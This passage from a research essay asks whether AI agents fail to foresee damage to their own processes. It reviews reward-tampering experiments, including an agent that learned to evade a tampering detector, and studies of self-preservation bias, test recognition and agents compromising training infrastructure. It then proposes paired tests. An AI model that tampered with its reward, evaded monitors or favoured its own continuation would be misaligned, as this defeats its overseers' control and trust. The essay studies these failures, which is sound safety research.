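Lewandowski and colleagues give these agents an objective called *interactivity*. Let b be the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs together, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The interactivity over the next T steps is:

$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The first term measures how complex the agent's future behaviour is without knowledge of its past, and the second measures how complex it is given that past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple either way. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent that produces a thousand random digits and then repeats them scores high, because the repetition is complex by itself but easy to describe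 given the past. This agent needs enough memory to hold the digits, which illustrates one of the paper's theorems, that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that more capacity allows more of it.

The example also suggests that an agent can score highly without adapting much. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a thesis to mark it as speculative and philosophical.

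No program can compute K in general, so they use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its own future inputs and outputs. Let δ (delta) be the error of that forecast:

$$\hat{I}_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \Big( \delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1}) \Big)$$

The left-hand error comes from a frozen copy of the predictor, and the right-hand error from a copy that keeps learning. This resembles the learning-progress rewards for curious agents, except that the agent now looks for future behaviour it can't yet predict but could learn to. The predictor also has to forecast the agent's own policy.

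If an agent with this objective stops learning, it does worse than it could. This follows almost directly from the formula, because once the predictor stops changing, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The result doesn't imply that a frozen agent would be bad at repairing software.

The experiment used about the simplest possible setting, in which the agent observed only its own actions. The predictor was linear, and the policy was either an ordinary deep network or a deep linear one. The ordinary network had ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero between layers and let the network represent curved and irregular functions. The linear network had many layers without this step. The ordinary network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its interactivity up by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed predictor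 could follow for a while but not indefinitely. Adding layers to the linear network helped a lot, and widening it helped a little.

This result somewhat favours the obstacle view, because the networks that engineers normally use failed even when nothing outside them changed. The researchers suggest that the ordinary network may have undergone *loss of plasticity*, a gradual decline in the ability to learn. But a linear predictor may also have suited a linear policy. The experiment tested whether a network can keep learning from its own changing behaviour. It did not include language models or any task beyond self-prediction, and it did not test whether a network can recognise that something could damage it.

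### A language model that writes its own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method for training language models to write the data for their own weight updates. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on this list, then tests the updated copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The program tries several lists for each passage and trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

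The researchers compared this with other ways of teaching Qwen2.5-7B the contents of a passage. The table shows the percentage of questions that the updated models answered correctly.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
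| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A small model thus learned to write notes that taught it slightly more than a much stronger model's notes did. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose settings, such as the size of each update, for its own training on visual puzzles. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them after a suitable update.

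Zweiger and colleagues ran into the problem of an agent whose own state affects the result of its actions. How much an update helps depends on the parameters it changes, but the model can't read its parameters, and its only input is the passage. Records of which notes worked for an earlier version may therefore be wrong for the current one, so the researchers tested new notes on the current model. Each test took 30 to 45 seconds because the program had to train a copy of the model and examine it. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system tries changes out instead of relying on the model to predict their effects.

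The problem can also arise when one model updates another. The researchers note that a separate teacher model could write the updates for a student. A teacher given only the passage would have no more information about the student's parameters than a model that writes its own updates has about its own.

When the researchers updated the model after each passage in a series, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse completely. Networks commonly forget in this way when people write the updates too. SEAL's reward didn't penalize forgetting, because it depended only on questions about the new passage. An agent that learned from such a reward could damage its older knowledge without getting any of its required predictions wrong.

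*STABLE* (2025) attributes SEAL's forgetting to the lack of any check on its updates, and adds one that can accept, shrink or reject each update. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing updates that harm earlier skills. Sutton calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable", though SEAL used none of the methods he has in mind.

SEAL also lets the model choose only the data and some settings for its updates, and a fixed program does the rest. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself, which could include rewriting its harness. A model that could make such edits could also change the program that applies its updates, and a bad edit to that program might prevent it from making good edits later.

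### Agents that maintain the systems that run them

Agents inside AI companies can have much closer access to the machines that run and train their models than coding agents on users' computers do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as using "code-executing agents" in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers increasingly use agents to write research and infrastructure code, monitor runs and solve technical problems. The research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in mid-August and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, 5.7 by November.

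Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% by November. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, though none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Most of this work doesn't alter the agent that does it. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents wrote training algorithms and prepared data for a small model, which on average then matched or outperformed the version its developers had trained. These agents were training a different network, so they would have kept running as before even if they had ruined it.

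An agent may also have less chance to learn from its mistakes when it builds a successor than when it changes itself. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes an agent that made and carried out the development decisions for a 27-billion-parameter coding model, using procedures that people had written. According to the paper, failures in such projects spread from one stage to the next, and their causes are hard to locate. Even an agent with an excellent model of itself could spoil some training data, and the harm might appear much later and in another network.

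Work on shared servers and training systems comes closer to the anvil problem. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days. Claude could treat the cluster like any other broken software, which fits the artifact view. But the incident also shows how much can depend on one obscure setting, and an agent that changed such a setting on the machines that ran it could stop itself and every copy that depended on them.

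Skilled administrators make this mistake too. They sometimes lock themselves out of a remote machine by changing its network settings, so a common precaution is to have the old settings return automatically unless someone confirms the new ones. An administrator who gets locked out has lost track of one dependency among many, and nobody takes this as evidence that administrators believe they are outside the network. An agent with wider access has more dependencies to track.

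An agent's actions can also interrupt training without changing its own parameters. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

The most direct form of self-alteration still seems uncommon. Dong and colleagues find that most of the systems they review improve themselves in some way, but few also change the process that improves them.

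### Does longer experience help?

An agent that runs for longer has more chances to learn about itself as well as more chances to fail. Javed argues that an agent that learns its own model of the world can correct it when it is wrong, whereas a simulator that people built stays wrong until they notice. If this is right, continual learning can help correct a poor self-model, but only if the agent receives the relevant evidence. Gallego's models learned to avoid the whisky from evidence in their scores, but Copilot CLI got only a vague error notice after its first accident. Running for another week would not have helped it if every notice had been as vague.

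Developers can also add protections as they extend an agent's access. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before the company merges them. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. That is useful, but the reviews would still have missed most of the bugs, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may overlook some of the same problems.

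Agents have become more successful at long tasks overall. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding problems at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Any new kinds of failure that came with longer tasks did not outweigh the gains in general ability.

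None of the sources used here measures how often agents disable or damage themselves as their runs get longer or their access widens. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which reports that over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these interventions followed an agent's damage to its own processes rather than an ordinary mistake in the work. It also sorts tasks by how long a person would need, which may differ greatly from how long the agent ran.

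## What experiments could reveal a blind spot?

An experiment could distinguish a Cartesian blind spot from ordinary carelessness, which accident reports can't do, but only in a setting where the agent can break or change its own parts. Most simulators don't allow this, though a few research groups have built small worlds that do, for at least some of the parts.

### A reward made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which the reward reaches the agent through physical objects. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room and collects apples. A separate program calculates the reward and stores it as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent learns from that distance, but it can also push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block distorts the reward for a single step, while moving the other distorts every later reward too.

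In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on a main task in which small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

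| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The first agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The detector in the second row was a network that had caught every episode of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

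In the approval methods, a supervisor scores each action by how good its long-term consequences are, and the agent tries only to get a high score for its next action. (The supervisor here was a network that had trained on the true reward.) The agent then had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it still grabbed them if they were on its way. Decoupled approval reduces this too. The agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The score it reads is:

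$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$$

Here δ (delta) is the supervisor's approval of action k in situation s, and c is the distortion in the new situation s′, which depends on the action the agent took. In a made-up example, collecting an apple deserves a score of 1, and pushing a block deserves 0 but adds 10 to the reading. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the push. If it instead pushes half the time and chooses independently which action to ask about, it reads an average of 6 for the apple and 5 for the push. The distortion adds an average of 5 to both scores, so the apple correctly scores higher.

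The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so it would not cover an agent that could persuade its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular. Approval also reduced tampering more than decoupling did, and it depends on a supervisor who can judge long-term consequences.

The agents in REALab easily learned how the blocks affected their reward, since training gave them many chances to move the blocks and see what happened. As with language models that tamper with their scoring, this result fits the artifact view only for the reward channel, because nothing in the room can damage the network that chooses the actions. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, and a test for a blind spot has a similar difficulty.

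### Corrupted senses and readable programs

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, listed more of the parts an agent might corrupt. An agent could alter its reward or the function that computes it, its observations or the process that produces them, and its beliefs or the procedure that updates them. The designers' definition of the reward determines which of these the agent has a reason to alter. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can gain by closing its eyes. If it earns reward for believing that the room is clean, closing its eyes won't help, but editing its memory might.

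They demonstrated four of the six with a small approximation of AIXI on a grid. Stepping on a blue tile corrupted either the reward or the observations, for instance by making every square look like gold. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile. AIXI can represent all four cases because each one changes only which percepts follow which actions and leaves the agent's way of choosing intact.

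Botworld, which MIRI released in 2014, does make the agent part of the world. Its robots live on a grid, and each runs a program on a small simulated computer. A robot can read another robot's program, take it apart and use the parts to build a robot that runs a different program. In one game, a robot can trade cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100, but its partner first checks the robot's program for instructions that commit it to the trade. An approximation of AIXI can't win this game, however long it trains. This is a concrete example of Soares's point that AIXI can't bargain with someone who can read its source code.

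*Exploring Botworld* presents Botworld as a tool for explaining such cases and finding minimal examples, not for running competitions. A reader asked whether it could make decision theories compete against each other. A commenter replied that nobody could program those theories in general, and that any situation simple enough to program was probably simple enough to work out by hand.

Language models remove part of that obstacle, since they can attempt an unfamiliar game without anyone writing a strategy for them. But a model that steered a Botworld robot would run on a computer outside the grid and survive the robot's destruction, so the experiment would test how the model reasons about a game piece. A harness is a better target because it is a working part of the agent and an ordinary command can stop it.

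### The same hazard for the agent and for another program

The most informative test would present one hazard in two versions. Suppose a coding agent has to free some memory on a server that is running two copies of its harness, one for the agent's own session and one for a colleague's. The obvious clean-up command would kill the agent's session in one version and the colleague's in the other. The agent can find out which session is which with the same effort in both versions. The loss is also the same, because each session holds the only copy of a file the user needs, and the harness can restart the agent to finish the task.

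Only a higher failure rate on the agent's own session than on another session would indicate a blind spot. A high rate on both would indicate carelessness, which is common even in the strongest models. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve current models control a simulated robot in household scenes where an ordinary instruction would cause harm. When asked whether the instructions were risky, ten of the models recognized more than 87% of the dangers. When controlling the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, judged it risky to close a microwave door with a cat in the way, but then hit the cat with the door. An agent that killed its own harness in a third of its trials might therefore kill any other harness just as often.

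The test also needs a harmless version, in which the command would stop only an abandoned process. Otherwise an agent that refuses every kill command would seem to understand the danger. *SEAM* (2026) used such controls for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the hazard appeared only on the screen, general-purpose models that acted without reasoning beforehand carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks, while those that reasoned first carried it out in 17.5% to 51.9%. The same models completed at least 91.8% of the harmless versions, so neither inability nor blanket refusal explains the results.

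None of the studies discussed here ran the paired test on running processes. The nearest comparison of hazards is in *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which gave instructions to five agents in simulated homes. All five refused to harm themselves more often than they refused to damage their surroundings. GPT-4o, for example, refused 21.8% of instructions to harm itself and 11.6% of instructions to damage its surroundings, though it refused 84.7% of instructions to harm people. A blind spot would produce the opposite pattern, but this result is weak evidence against one. "Stick your hand in the oven" and "set fire to the curtains" are different tasks, and both instructions name the harm, so the agents didn't have to discover it.

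Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, matched the two sides much more closely, though for mistakes in text instead of damage. The same error, such as a wrong sum, appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. Tsui measured the difference as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

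Fourteen models that don't reason at length before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5%. They could fix an error when it seemed to be the user's, but often didn't fix the same error when it seemed to be their own. Reasoning models showed little or no difference. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason answered 88.9% of school mathematics problems correctly when the error seemed to be the user's and 91.6% when it seemed to be its own.

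The gap seems to come from training data that rarely contains examples of self-correction. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples that included self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot across the models by 89.3%. So a network can learn something and fail to apply it to itself, which is consistent with the obstacle view, and fairly ordinary training can mostly repair the failure, which is consistent with the artifact view. However, Tsui planted the errors and concludes only that correction depends on whose turn the text appears in. When the models had made the mistakes themselves, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when they were presented as the user's.

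### How large a difference would count?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent kills its own session in 12 of 200 trials and the colleague's in 4 of 200. The failure rates are 6% and 2%. The usual 95% interval for the difference is:

$$0.06 - 0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{200}} \approx 0.04 \pm 0.038$$

The data are therefore compatible with a true difference anywhere from 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, but this range comes from an approximation that is unreliable when failures are so rare. In an exact calculation, if the agent were equally likely to fail in both versions, 16 failures would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 7% of the time. The result would justify running more trials, but it would not be enough to establish a difference between the versions.

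Comparing the trials pair by pair can help. Suppose the 200 pairs use 200 different tasks, and the agent failed both versions in three of them. Those three probably contained unusually tempting commands and don't help separate the two views. The agent failed only on its own session in nine pairs and only on the colleague's in one. If the two kinds of failure were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

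If the true failure rates were 6% and 2%, an experiment with 200 trials of each version would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. An 80% chance would require about 370 trials of each. If each version failed 4 times in 200 trials, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.7 to 2.7 percentage points, which would rule out a large blind spot but not a small one. The tasks also need to vary, since hundreds of repetitions of one task might reveal only a quirk of that task.

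### What could imitate or hide a blind spot?

The easiest mistake is to give the agent unequal information in the two cases being compared. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) requires that the agent be able to find a planted hazard, have a reason to act on it, and already have the information it needs to decline. Copilot CLI may not have had that information when it killed its own harness. In the paired test, the information must also be equally easy to find in both cases. If the process list labels the colleague's session but the agent has to trace its own, more failures with its own session might only reflect the longer search.

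Giving the agent too much information can hide a blind spot. In *SEAM*, a one-sentence description of the hazard from the user cut the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22% for the general-purpose models. Even a neutral hint can change the results. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the aim of their boat race was to complete laps, its score on the intended task rose from −9 to 22. A prompt that tells an agent to take care of its own process would therefore test whether the agent follows advice.

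Memorized text can also make a blind spot harder to detect. Manuals and bug reports describe some of the ways programs shut themselves down, and a model may avoid those without being able to work out a new one. Çağatan and Zhao left the rules of their games out of the prompts partly because the models' training data might have included descriptions of the games.

The answer format can also change the result. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that a model assigned to avoid going offline for ten minutes almost always refused a harmful action when it had to choose from fixed options, but took one in every sampled response when it answered in its own words or used a tool. Both versions of the paired test should therefore use the same working tools, and a questionnaire can't replace them.

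A model may also recognize the test. Chang and colleagues had to state in the prompt that the home was real, because agents otherwise often called the baby a doll before acting on it. If recognition affected both versions equally, it would distort the failure rates but not necessarily create a difference between them. But the version that threatens the agent's own process looks more like a test of whether AI systems resist shutdown. A model might let its session end on purpose to appear obedient, which would look like a blind spot.

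Agents might also favour themselves. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether a slightly better system should replace an existing one. For each scenario, a model answered once as the existing system and once as its replacement, with the same test scores both times. Thirteen models reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The opposite reversal was extremely rare, so chance doesn't explain the pattern. An agent with this bias might check commands more carefully when its own session is at risk, which could hide a weakness in predicting what would happen to it.

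Researchers could separate what an agent foresees from what it prefers. The harness would pause the command just before it runs and ask the agent which programs the command will stop, too late for the question to influence that command. If the agent left out its own session but would have named the colleague's, it failed to foresee the damage to itself. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have accepted the loss or might not have thought of it until asked.

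### Harder versions of the test

An agent could pass the basic test because warnings about killing one's own process are common, or because it has practised similar tasks. Three variants would make these explanations less likely. In each, the researchers would compare the agent with another program or agent under the same conditions.

| Test | Artifact view expects | Obstacle view expects | Closest study discussed here |
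|---|---|---|---|
| A command threatens the agent's own process or another program's | Equal failure rates | More failures on its own | Tsui, for errors in text |
| A tool or note changes without notice | It finds the fault equally often in both cases | It misses the fault more often in its own tools or notes | A study of ambiguous tool errors, with no second agent |
| An invented rule makes an action dangerous | It applies the rule equally to both | It applies the rule to the other program but overlooks itself | Earlier experiments with invented chatbots, with no danger |
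| Researchers alter the network's internal representation of itself | There is no gap to remove | The gap shrinks | Tsui, for errors in text |

For the second test, the harness could silently make the agent's search tool skip some files. In the other version, a colleague's agent would have the same fault, and the first agent would have to explain the colleague's agent's odd results. An agent with a blind spot might suspect the colleague's tool but treat its own results as facts about the files. The experiment could also use altered notes instead of a faulty tool. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* includes a simpler fault, in which a save command returns an error that doesn't show whether the save succeeded. An agent that repeats the command without checking may save the same thing twice. This measures whether agents check a doubtful tool, but the test would need a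 second agent's tool to show whether they treat their own tools differently.

For the third test, researchers could invent a piece of software and write its manual. The manual might state, without mentioning the agent, that any session loses its memory if someone deletes a certain file. The agent would have to work out that this rule covers its own session. Its training text could not contain a warning about this danger, although the agent would still have general knowledge about files and sessions. Unlike Gallego's models in the whisky game, the agent would have to get it right the first time.

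The fourth test would look inside the network for the cause of a gap. Tsui recorded the activations of two small models when an error appeared in the model's own turn and when it appeared in the user's, then averaged the difference. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for the user's turn generally made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. A very strong shift sometimes worsened performance.

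The same method could compare an agent's activations when it is about to kill its own process with its activations when it is about to kill another program's. If shifting the first pattern towards the second made the agent more careful, while random shifts did not, the way it represents itself would be partly causing the failures. If the agent became less careful, it might have lost track of which process was its own. The method requires access to the network's activations, so outside researchers could apply it only to models whose parameters are public. The developers of the strongest closed models would have to run it themselves.

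Broader safety tests could include some of these cases with little extra work. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) studies coding agents that control robots and sorts unsafe outcomes into four categories by what they harm. One category is the computing system the agent runs on. Researchers could add a second robot with the same software, put the same fault into either robot's configuration, and compare how often the agent causes or misses it in each.
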